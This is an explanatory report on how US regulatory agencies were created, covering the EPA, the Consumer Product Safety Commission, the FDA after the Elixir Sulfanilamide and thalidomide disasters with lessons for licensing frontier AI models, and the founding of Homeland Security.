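Each of the EPA's programs follows its own law, and no single statute sets out the agency's mission or how it should weigh one goal against another. The Clean Air Act does not let the agency consider cost when it sets the main national air quality standards, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001, but the pesticide law requires it to weigh a product's risks against its economic benefits. The EPA can therefore reach different decisions about similar risks depending on which law applies.

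The Ash Council wanted the agency mainly so that the government could treat pollution as one problem. It recommended divisions for research, standards and enforcement rather than for air, water and land. Ruckelshaus adopted part of this idea, but the EPA kept separate offices for air, water and other programs. Each had its own statute, budget and supporters in Congress, and several committees divided the agency's oversight between them, which has made it hard to treat pollution as one problem. An EPA history describes the agency as "not a carefully crafted well integrated organization in the beginning" (EPA).

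Some members of Congress tried to turn the EPA into a department with a statute of its own. The House passed such a bill in 1990 and the Senate passed one in 1993, but the two houses never agreed on a text.

The EPA has no founding law, but it would still be hard to abolish. Many statutes now assign duties to its administrator, and a president who wanted to close the agency would need Congress to change those statutes.

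### Why presidents can no longer do this

In 1983, the Supreme Court made reorganization plans much harder to use. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States in 1974 after his student visa expired, and the House reversed the decision in 1975 under a law that let either house do so. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Court ruled that Congress could change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. This made one-house vetoes unconstitutional, including the one in the law on reorganization plans.

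The ruling also cast doubt on the agencies that presidents had already created by plan, so in 1984 Congress ratified every plan that had taken effect. It then changed the procedure to require the approval of both houses and the president's signature. Congress would consider plans on a fast track, but a plan would fail if either house did not act.

No president has used the 1984 version of the reorganization authority. Ronald Reagan signed it on November 8, 1984, and it expired on December 31. Presidents could submit plans only while Congress was in session, and the Senate had already adjourned for the year. The last plans date from 1980, when Jimmy Carter reorganized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 1984 law also barred plans that created an agency outside an existing department or independent agency, so a president could not use it to create another EPA even if Congress revived it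 unchanged.

Several presidents have asked Congress to restore the authority. In 2004 the House passed a version limited mainly to intelligence agencies, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Barack Obama asked for a broader version in 2012 to merge six trade and business agencies. At a Senate hearing, the committee's senior Republican pointed out that Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security without that authority. An administration official replied that Congress had done so only in response to a crisis. The bill did not advance any further.

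The most recent attempt began in February 2025, when Republicans in both houses introduced the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), mainly to shrink the government. The bill would let a reorganization plan abolish enforcement functions and programs created by statute. A plan could not increase the total number of federal workers or total spending, and it still could not give an agency functions that no law authorized. A House committee approved the bill in March, 23 to 20. Connolly (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, argued that Republicans wanted it because Congress would never approve President Trump's cuts through the normal process.

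In June 2025, Republicans on a Senate committee added a similar provision to the party's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority. The provision would have lasted ten years and given the White House $100 million for the work, according to Government Executive's *Senate reconciliation bill would give Trump ‘carte blanche’ to reorganize agencies* (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that it did not belong in a budget bill, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian rejects GOP attempt to authorize states to conduct immigration enforcement*. It would then have needed 60 votes, and Republicans had only 53 seats (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Referee Rejects Federal Workforce Measures in GOP Bill*).

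The House bill became eligible for a floor vote on January 27, 2026, and Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, listed no further action as of June. Even if Congress passed it in the last weeks of 2026, the authority would expire on December 31.

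## The Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1967 to 1981

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates the safety of toys, appliances, tools and most other household goods. Congress created it in October 1972, after a temporary study commission estimated that consumer products were involved in about 20 million injuries and 30,000 deaths a year. No single disaster had prompted Congress to act. Household accidents killed or injured people one or a few at a time, and most never made the national news.

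### One product at a time

Congress had already passed several laws on dangerous products, each covering only one kind. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, who chaired the Commerce Committee, traced the Flammable Fabrics Act of 1953 to young women who had burned to death in imported sweaters. A 1956 law dealt with refrigerators in which children had become trapped and suffocated. Kelman (1974), in *Regulation by the numbers*, notes that most of these laws came in the late 1960s, when consumer protection was popular. Several agencies shared enforcement, and most household products had no safety regulator.

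After Magnuson nearly lost his seat in 1962, his staff helped him build a record as a defender of consumers. Michael Pertschuk, the committee's chief counsel, was the most important staff member on product safety. They had an ally in Ralph Nader, a young lawyer. His 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed carmakers for injuries that most people blamed on bad drivers, and Congress passed a car safety law the next year. Reporters such as Morton Mintz of the Washington Post followed the committee's work closely, and the publicity helped its bills.

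### Counting the injured

In November 1967 Congress set up the National Commission on Product Safety, on a resolution by Magnuson and Norris Cotton, the committee's senior Republican. President Johnson appointed its seven members the following March, with Arnold Elkind, a New York lawyer, as chairman. The others included a consumer columnist for newspapers, the head of the testing laboratory at Sears, and Pertschuk.

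The commission held 22 days of hearings. *Governing Safety*, a historian's study of the transcripts, describes them as largely a debate about self-regulation. Trade associations, retailers and Underwriters Laboratories, a nonprofit company that tests electrical goods, explained their certification programs and argued that these made federal rules unnecessary.

The commissioners disagreed, mainly because of how industries wrote their standards. Manufacturers had to reach a consensus, so the least careful companies could hold back the rest, and nobody could enforce the resulting standards. A company that spent money on safety also risked losing sales to one that did not. Competitors were reluctant to agree to remove a hazard because they feared breaking antitrust law. Some companies therefore had reasons to want a federal role. In August 1969 Underwriters Laboratories polled more than 50 industry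 officials on who should carry out 14 safety functions. For 12 of them, the officials preferred a new independent agency over both the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) and the Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards.

The commission published its final report in June 1970. The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970) reprints its main findings, including 110,000 permanent disabilities a year and a possible annual cost of more than $5.5 billion. The commission named 16 categories containing unreasonably hazardous products. These included glass doors and panels in homes, which caused about 150,000 injuries a year, and rotary lawnmowers, which caused about 140,000.

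These totals were rough, and Elkind told the senators that the commission had not found good, reliable sources of data. It had drawn on the National Health Survey, in which the government interviewed a sample of households, and on insurance claims, doctors' reports and consumer complaints. It had also tried out a system in which hospitals near Washington and Memphis reported injuries by touch-tone telephone. The totals included every injury "connected with" a product, whether or not the product was defective. When Magnuson asked how many injuries and deaths a new law could prevent, Elkind estimated 10 to 20 percent.

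Later CPSC estimates give the 20 million figure some support. The agency estimated that emergency rooms treated about 8 million product-related injuries in 1976, and that they saw about 40 percent of all such injuries needing medical care. Together these imply a total of 20 million, though the match may be partly luck, because Congress's auditors found faults in how the agency had chosen its sample of hospitals. Elkind's claim that Americans were in more danger at home than on the highways is weaker. It may have been true of injuries, but more than 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads.

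### A substitute for a disaster

The commission's work put product safety in the newspapers, as a crash or an oil spill had done for other causes, and gave senators a large number to quote. The commission also had time to write a bill, and a draft Consumer Product Safety Act came with its final report. At a hearing on June 24, 1970, Magnuson said he would introduce the bill within a couple of hours. Pertschuk had served on the commission while working for the committee that would consider its proposals, so the two bodies were unlikely to disagree much.

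The hearings had effects before Congress created the agency. In 1969 Elkind's commission showed dangerous toys to a Senate subcommittee, and Congress passed a toy safety act that year. Magnuson thought lawnmower companies had begun to compete over whose machine was safest.

However, the study commission prompted legislation more slowly than a disaster had. Congress took 28 months to act on the report, whereas it passed the Federal Aviation Act about three months after the collisions of 1958. The delay also gave the business lobby time to respond. The National Business Council for Consumer Affairs' *Safety in the Marketplace* accepted the figure of 20 million but argued that no single action would greatly reduce accidents, because users and their surroundings also contributed to them.

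### The Senate's plan for the FDA

The Nixon administration wanted to leave product safety with HEW, which already ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and proposed giving the HEW secretary more power. Magnuson's allies thought the FDA had been too timid. In March 1972 they introduced a much larger bill that would have moved the FDA out of HEW and into an independent agency, under a single administrator, that would also handle consumer product safety. The administration asked Congress to raise the FDA's budget by about 70 percent, which critics saw as an attempt to head off the plan.

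The Senate passed its bill in June. The House version, passed in September, left the FDA in HEW and created a separate commission for consumer products alone. The final act followed the House on both points, and Nixon signed it on October 27. The Senate plan would have disrupted the FDA, which had its own industries and congressional overseers, while the House plan required HEW and other departments to give up only a few small programs. Magnuson's side got an independent agency, but a much smaller one than it had sought.

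### What the 1972 act provided

The CPSC had five members with seven-year terms, whom the president could dismiss only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Elkind's commission had argued for independence because product safety would lose out inside a large department, where it would have to compete for money and staff. Magnuson was less sure that independence was enough, since some commissions had become captives of the industries they regulated. Elkind's commission had also proposed a Consumer Safety Advocate, modeled on Sweden's ombudsman, to argue for consumers before the new agency, but Congress left that out.

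The agency's purpose was to protect the public from an "unreasonable risk of injury." *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a 1975 note in the Indiana Law Review, explains that whether a risk was unreasonable depended on how likely and how severe the injury was, and on how preventing it would affect the product's price and usefulness. Buyers know that a sharp knife is dangerous and accept the risk, but the risk is different with a vaporizer that can scald a child who tips it over, if parents do not realize how hot the water gets.

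The act gave the CPSC several ways to deal with such a product:

- It could set a mandatory safety standard for a whole type of product.
- It could ban a product if no feasible standard would protect the public.
- It could order a company to notify buyers of a substantial hazard, and to repair or replace the product or refund its price.
- It could ask a federal court to seize a product that posed an imminent danger, or to order a recall.

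The CPSC also took over four older laws, on flammable fabrics, household poisons, child-resistant packaging and refrigerators. It did not get the power to approve products before they went on sale. Senator Cotton had asked whether makers of lawnmowers and appliances should have to submit new models to the agency before selling them, as drug companies did with the FDA. Elkind replied that this would cost too much for such a wide range of goods. The CPSC therefore usually learns of a hazard after people have bought the product.

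Congress gave outsiders an unusually large role in the agency's work. Anyone could petition the agency to start work on a standard or a ban, and could sue if it refused or did not answer within 120 days. The agency also had to invite outsiders to draft its standards, and it could pay part of their costs. Once it had accepted an offer, it generally could not write a competing draft. Congress hoped to involve consumer groups, but this process left the agency without full control over setting standards, its most important power.

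### Three standards in four years

The CPSC opened in May 1973. It soon banned certain spray adhesives as an imminent hazard because of evidence that they could cause genetic damage, but withdrew the finding when scientists could not reproduce the results. It won a court case against the maker of an automobile trouble light whose exposed prongs could electrocute the user. The judge called the light a deathtrap and ordered a recall.

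Setting standards took much longer. Congress's auditors reported in *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (Comptroller General of the United States, 1977) that the agency had issued only three under the new act by June 1977, for swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks. The act allowed 330 days for each, but they took an average of 834. The three products accounted for less than 1 percent of the injuries that emergency rooms treated. Petty's *Regulation vs. the Market* reports that a bicycle standard under one of the older laws took more than five years.

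The auditors blamed this on poor injury data, a failure to set priorities, and the arrangement for outside drafting. Agency staff attended the drafters' meetings but had a policy of not interfering, even when they saw problems, and then took a long time to evaluate the drafts. Lack of money does not explain these problems. Congress had given the agency about $157 million by the end of fiscal 1977, an average of more than $30 million a year, while Elkind had told the senators it would need $10 million.

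The right to petition also led to trouble. In 1974 a gun control group asked the agency to ban handgun ammunition. The agency replied that it had no authority to do so, but a federal court ordered it to consider the petition. In 1976 Congress forbade the agency to restrict firearms or ammunition, in an act that otherwise strengthened its powers and independence.

### The 1981 amendments

By 1981 many politicians in both parties thought the government regulated too much, and President Reagan's budget office wanted to abolish the CPSC. Congress kept the agency but rewrote its procedures in that summer's budget law. The CPSC now had to rely on an industry's voluntary standard if the standard was likely to reduce the risk adequately and most companies were likely to follow it. To issue a mandatory rule, it had to publish a detailed analysis of costs and benefits and find that the rule was the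 least burdensome one that would work. Congress also repealed the section that let petitioners sue when the agency denied their petitions.

Robert Adler, then the commission's acting chairman, told senators that the agency had issued only nine mandatory rules under these procedures in 33 years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2014). Over the same period, it had helped write or improve hundreds of voluntary standards. Adler said these standards were important but had limits, and that a mandatory rule could take years and cost millions of dollars.

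The 1981 law also made it harder to warn the public about a named product, because the agency had to give the manufacturer notice and could not release most of what companies reported. *The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Felcher, 2002) cites a recall notice that mentioned no injuries although two children had died.

The agency's budget shrank as well. GAO (1997) reported a budget of about $42.5 million to cover some 15,000 kinds of product. After inflation, that was less than half the agency's average budget in the mid-1970s. The staff fell from almost 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007.

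Cotton had foreseen this at the 1970 hearing, when he warned that Congress often started ambitious programs and then gave them too few people to enforce the law. Product safety was especially vulnerable to this because manufacturers noticed every rule that affected them, while the people a rule protected did not know who they were. Elkind had said that most Americans assumed accidents would happen to "the other guy." A study commission could draw attention to the total harm from accidents for a time, but it closed once it had reported, and the new agency had to win its budget every year without that help.

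### Lead paint and the 2008 act

In the summer of 2007, Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys made in China, many because of lead paint. Reporters found that the CPSC had only one full-time toy tester. This time there was a focusing event, but it drew attention mainly to the weakness of an existing agency. Nancy Nord, the CPSC's acting chairman, opposed parts of a Senate bill that would have strengthened it.

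Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in July 2008, by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* notes that cuts in staff and resources had led many observers to doubt that the agency could do its job. The act raised the agency's authorized funding and the maximum penalties. It also set strict limits on lead in children's products and required independent laboratories to test them, usually before sale. The agency could now turn voluntary standards for cribs and other infant products into mandatory ones without making the findings that the 1981 law required.

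The recovery was partial because most products for adults stayed under the 1981 procedures. Small manufacturers complained about the cost of testing, and in 2011 Congress told the agency to look for ways to reduce it.

It is hard to tell how many lives the agency has saved. The Cato Institute's *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety*, written in 1991 by a critic, found no reliable public evidence that it had saved any. According to Consumer Reports' *Consumer Product Safety* (2025), the agency estimated 49,000 deaths and 34 million injuries a year between 2018 and 2020. Per person, both figures are close to those of 1970. The comparison is weak because counting methods have changed and an older population has more serious falls. Most of these accidents also do not involve a defect that a safety standard could fix.

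### The plan to move it into the health department

In 2025 the White House proposed to abolish the CPSC as a separate body and move its work into the Department of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor. This would reverse Congress's 1972 decision to make the agency separate and would require a new statute. The National Consumers League publicized a letter from 158 consumer advocates opposing the proposal. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the agency's three Democratic commissioners, and the courts let the dismissals take effect while the commissioners challenged them.

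The move had not happened by the fall of 2026. The agency was down to one member, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, until two new commissioners joined him in August and September and restored its quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). In October the agency publicized a report by its inspector general that credited Feldman's leadership with improving its management. But in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026), former staff members feared that more than a year of cuts had left the agency weaker than ever.

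The agency is also changing how it counts injuries. The FDA, then part of HEW, began recruiting hospitals for the national reporting system in 1971, and the CPSC has relied on it since. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) pointed to reports that a private contractor working on the overhaul was asking for data on children's injuries from vaccines, which the CPSC does not regulate. Some hospital lawyers questioned the request.

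## The Food and Drug Administration after Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. Congress gave it that power in two steps, each after a drug had killed or injured people. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. A 1962 law also required them to prove that the drug worked and to wait for the agency's approval. Both times, a reform bill was already in trouble in Congress when the disaster became public, and Congress strengthened the existing agency instead of creating a new one.

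### Policing after the sale

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited the sale of adulterated or mislabeled food and drugs across state lines. A bureau of the Department of Agriculture enforced it and took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930. The FDA could seize goods and refer sellers for prosecution, but only after the goods were on the market. Companies did not have to test their drugs, and a lethal drug was legal if its label was accurate and it met its own standard of strength. The American Medical Association (AMA) ran a private council that awarded a seal to drugs it considered safe and effective, but companies could sell drugs without the seal.

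In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to replace the 1906 act. David Cavers, a law professor, advised the officials who drafted the bill. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the drafters were told to keep the FDA as a policing body, so the bill did not require companies to get a license for a drug. He thought licensing would have had no chance in Congress, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to run a licensing system.

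Senator Royal Copeland of New York, who later led the Senate's inquiry into air safety, introduced the bill in June 1933. He admitted afterward that he had not read all of it. Food, drug and cosmetics companies had plants or shops in almost every congressional district. Publishers feared losing advertising, and newspapers mostly ignored the bill. In five years it reached the front page of the New York Times once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

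The law barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, so its staff assembled an exhibit of products they could not remove from sale. A reporter called it the "Chamber of Horrors." According to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the exhibit included a radium tonic that had killed its users and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman. It also included Banbar, a useless weed extract sold to diabetics, whose maker had been tried and acquitted. National women's organizations supported the bill throughout.

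By the fall of 1937 the House and Senate had each passed a version of the bill but had not agreed on one. The Senate had weakened the FDA's power to seize a product in several places at once. The House had voted 190 to 70 to leave advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, whose officials had lobbied hard to keep it. Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on insecticide residue. Cavers nevertheless thought Congress was almost certain to pass some law, and that the industries wanted it to be weak.

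### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze and destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's appearance, flavor and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

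On October 11 the AMA received reports of deaths in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a New York doctor. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company had already telegraphed its customers to return the product but had not told them it was deadly. The FDA made the company send a stronger message and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the product. They went through thousands of sales slips. In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on a fresh grave, where the family had left the dead man's medicines.

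Searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports 105 deaths, including those of 34 children.

The FDA could seize the drug only because its label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. Ballentine writes that if the company had called it a "solution," the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it.

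### What the deaths added to the bill

The stalled bill would have let the FDA seize the elixir as a dangerous drug, without relying on its name. But Cavers concluded that it probably would not have prevented the deaths, because the FDA would still have acted only after the drug was on sale. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky therefore wrote bills requiring clearance before sale. The Senate passed Copeland's in May 1938 without debate. A House committee put Chapman's version into the larger bill, which Roosevelt signed on June 25.

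Under the new section, a company had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's formula and manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. If the Secretary of Agriculture did not object, the application took effect after 60 days, which the secretary could extend to 180. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. This was a weak form of premarket approval, since a company could sell the drug if officials ran out of time. Most of the act took effect a year after the signing, but this section applied at once.

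The poisoning had much less influence on the other disputes over the bill. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. On June 1 the House passed a clause that would have allowed opponents of a food or drug regulation to challenge it in any of more than 80 federal district courts. Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace had warned that keeping the 1906 act would be better than accepting the clause. Negotiators softened the clause before the final vote.

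### Carpenter and Sin's question

Scholars often explain regulation as politicians' response to public anger over a dramatic event. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin call this explanation the tragedy narrative and examine it in their article on the 1938 act, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). In *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that the agency and its allies in Congress deserve most of the credit for the law because they determined how the public and lawmakers interpreted the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

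There is good evidence that officials used publicity about the elixir deaths to build support for drug licensing. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's book, the press at first played the story down as one about Black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease. Then Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace distributed a photograph of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat. FDA officials traveled with reporters during the search for the elixir and argued for a licensing system. Asterisk's review of the book describes the victims as mostly Black men, which is doubtful because about a third of them were children.

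Cavers's account is also evidence against the idea that public anger forced Congress to act. Many people knew of the deaths because newspapers and radio had carried warnings about the elixir, but few knew about the bill. Five months after Roosevelt signed it, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

Carpenter's argument is weaker for the act's most important provision, the requirement that drugs be cleared before sale. Asterisk reports that the FDA had sought the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. Officials may have wanted it, but they left it out of the 1933 bill, and it had still not been added after four years of exhibits and support from senators. Cavers admitted he was a partisan of the bill, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the poisoning's effect on it. Without the deaths, Congress would probably have passed a food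 and drug law within a year or two, but with no check on drugs before sale. The elixir changed the content of the bill, whereas the midair collisions of 1958 sped up an existing plan.

### A bill about prices

Manufacturers submitted thousands of applications under the 1938 act. During the 1950s, according to Reason, FDA reviewers began weighing a drug's benefits against its risks instead of asking only whether it was poisonous. Critics objected that the act covered only safety and that doctors should judge whether a drug worked.

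In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices in his antitrust subcommittee, whose staff presented markups as high as 7,079 percent over the cost of materials. Companies objected that the figures ignored research and selling costs. Medical witnesses testified that many heavily advertised drugs were no better than older ones, or did not work at all. Kefauver's 1961 bill would therefore have required companies to prove that their drugs were effective and, after three years, to license their patents to competitors for a royalty.

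Congress was more willing to consider the first idea than the second. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee removed or weakened much of the bill, with help from industry lawyers and officials of the Kennedy administration. Kefauver denounced the changes on the Senate floor.

Meanwhile, doctors in Europe had linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, to severe birth defects. The William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA a month earlier. As a graduate student in 1937, she had helped study the elixir's toxicity.

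Kelsey held up thalidomide's approval without ever formally rejecting the drug. She found Merrell's evidence inadequate and told the company its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did this several times, despite the company's complaints to her superiors. In February 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in patients and asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug that November, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

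The 1938 act exempted drugs that qualified experts were testing, and Merrell had used the exemption to distribute more than two million thalidomide tablets to over a thousand American doctors. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. The FDA counted seventeen children born in the United States with defects caused by thalidomide, while thousands were born with such defects abroad.

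On July 15, 1962, the Washington Post published Morton Mintz's story about Kelsey under a headline that called her a "heroine." Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the story, in what Carpenter calls a leak timed to influence the bill. In August President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal and asked Congress for stronger provisions, and the Senate unanimously passed a revised bill. Kennedy signed it on October 10.

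The new law did not closely address the thalidomide disaster. It required proof that a drug worked, but thalidomide's problem was safety, and the 1938 act already let the FDA refuse an unsafe drug. Proof that thalidomide worked as a sedative would not have protected anyone. Congress enacted the requirement because Kefauver had already written it into a bill and the scare made it hard to oppose. His plan to license patents, which had no connection with birth defects, was dropped. Almost the only result of the price hearings was a rule that labels show a drug's generic name prominently, so that doctors could more easily prescribe cheaper versions.

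### What changed in 1962

Under the amendments, a company could no longer sell a new drug simply because the FDA had not acted on its application. The agency had to approve the drug first, and it had 180 days to do so or offer the company a hearing. The company also had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not, to distinguish the drug's effect from ordinary recovery. The law required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions, and gave the FDA control of prescription drug advertising, which the agency had failed to win in 1938.

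The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs that had gone on sale since 1938. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help review more than 3,000 of them, and the agency eventually found about 1,000 ineffective.

The statute left much of the detail to the FDA. The agency's regulations divided human testing into three phases, from small safety trials to large trials of effectiveness, and companies hired specialists to meet the requirements. Carpenter uses the term "conceptual power" for the FDA's ability to define the terms in which companies and scientists thought about drugs. The FDA had this power because no company could market a new drug without its approval.

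### The costs of saying no

Victims of a harmful drug and their families know to blame the FDA for approving it, but patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug may never hear of it. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that FDA reviewers who feel uneasy about an unfamiliar product therefore tend to delay or block it. By the 1970s, critics were complaining of a "drug lag" because some medicines reached European patients years before American ones.

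Patients with AIDS and cancer had more influence over the agency than those critics. In the 1980s they demanded earlier access to experimental drugs, and the FDA agreed to approve some drugs based on fewer trials or early signs of benefit. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The drug lag has since disappeared, according to Asterisk's reviewer, a former FDA employee. *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a 2024 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, warns of the danger of regulatory capture. It cites an estimate that fees pay for 65 percent of the agency's work, and notes that companies negotiate every five years over how the FDA will use them.

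The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good job ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. During those years, the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks and strokes.

### When an existing agency is enough

The FDA had chemists and inspectors before either disaster, and its staff came out of both looking competent. By contrast, the Bureau of Air Commerce was itself under suspicion after the 1935 crash that killed Senator Cutting, and the Atomic Energy Commission had lost public trust by the time Congress abolished it. Lawmakers who admire an agency's staff have little reason to create another agency. The FDA's standing was not permanent, however. Ten years after Kennedy honored Kelsey, the Senate voted to move the agency's work into a new consumer safety body.

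Drugs also suited advance approval. Each had an identifiable maker, a formula and a stated use, and the maker had to sell it through pharmacies and doctors. Congress could therefore require a single approval before a drug reached patients. It did not give the Consumer Product Safety Commission a similar power over its far more varied goods. Adding to an old agency's authority works best when the agency has expert staff, a good reputation and a product it can check before sale. Without that check, an agency with new powers may still have to track down dangerous products after they are sold, as the FDA did with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

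### A gate for frontier AI

Proposals for an "FDA for algorithms" predate today's most capable models. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) compares the state of AI with drug development shortly before Elixir Sulfanilamide, when companies decided for themselves what to test. It proposes a scheme based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would need authorization before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on what the model must demonstrate. The company would then run the tests, and the regulator would specify how it could release the model. By 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expressed support for some form of approval.

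*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that AI companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps later be required to get permission. The first two stages resemble the FDA's early history because the regulator would receive information before it could require approval.

The FDA is powerful because a company cannot market a drug without its approval. AI Now's main objection is that AI has no equivalent requirement, and the existing checks are "haphazard." One, for example, covers cloud services that hold federal data but not the rest of the industry. It is also unclear who would have to apply for approval, since a retailer may build a system for its own use or adapt another company's model without putting a new product on the market.

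Advocates respond by proposing earlier approval. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider requiring approval for training an AI model, publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and selling access to it. Approval before publication is especially important because nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, whereas the FDA could recover most of the elixir. Salvador concedes that a company might still use an unapproved model internally, and that a regulator would have trouble noticing.

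If AI models need approval at the training stage, regulators need a rule for which models are covered. A 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which AI Now pointed out was just above the amount used to train the largest model then in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses computing power as its example of a proxy that can fail over time. It also warns that a specialized model may be dangerous in one field despite scoring poorly on general tests. Deciding what to review is easier for a drug regulator, since every new drug needs an application.

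The regulator would also have to know what to test. A drug company proposes a particular use, and a trial can measure whether patients improve. A general model has no single use, and Salvador lists choosing requirements and designing reliable tests among the main obstacles to his scheme. The FDA has encountered a version of this problem with medical devices. It has authorized more than a thousand that use machine learning, mostly narrow systems with fixed algorithms. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that none of them uses generative AI, and suggests that the agency may lack the tools to evaluate one that does. The same paper rates the FDA highly for its power to recall products and change their labels, so the agency's weakness is in testing rather than legal authority.

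Mark and Scher think that an approval system could survive a court challenge, but that Congress would have to pass a new statute to authorize it. They worry more that federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The 1938 and 1962 drug laws handle delay differently. Under a rule like that of 1938, a company could release its model if the regulator missed a deadline, so a dangerous model could be released because the regulator was overworked. Under a rule like that of 1962, the model would have to wait for approval, and the company would have good reason to complain to Congress.

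## The Department of Homeland Security, 2001 to 2003

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guards the borders, screens airline passengers, responds to disasters and helps protect computer networks. Congress created it in November 2002, 14 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. It did so mostly by moving existing agencies under one secretary. A commission had proposed a smaller version before the attacks, and President George W. Bush opposed creating a new department for almost nine months afterward.

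### The Hart–Rudman commission

The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, studied long-term threats to the country. Its *Road Map for National Security*, published on January 31, 2001, warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and recommended an independent National Homeland Security Agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense*, the commission wanted to form the agency by converting the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which Jimmy Carter had created through a reorganization plan. The Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol would have joined it.

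In March, Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas introduced a bill based on the proposal, and a Senate subcommittee heard from Hart and Rudman on April 3, but Congress went no further before September 11. Ten days after the attacks, another Senate committee held a hearing on whether the government was organized for the threat. The committee reprinted the commission's report in the published record, *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001).

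### An office in the White House

On October 8, 2001, Bush created an Office of Homeland Security by executive order and put Tom Ridge, the former governor of Pennsylvania, in charge. Three days later Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill to create a department. The White House argued that Ridge had enough authority because he saw the president several times a day. According to the Wilson Center, the budget director, Mitch Daniels, said "a committee of 535 people" would run the war on terrorism if Ridge had to answer to Congress.

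Ridge could coordinate agencies but could not give them orders or control their budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003) reports that the Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him, and that the attorney general announced a possible threat to banks on his own. Ridge also refused to testify to Congress, saying he was a presidential adviser, even after the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee asked him twice in writing. When he turned down a House subcommittee as well, its members threatened the budget of the president's office.

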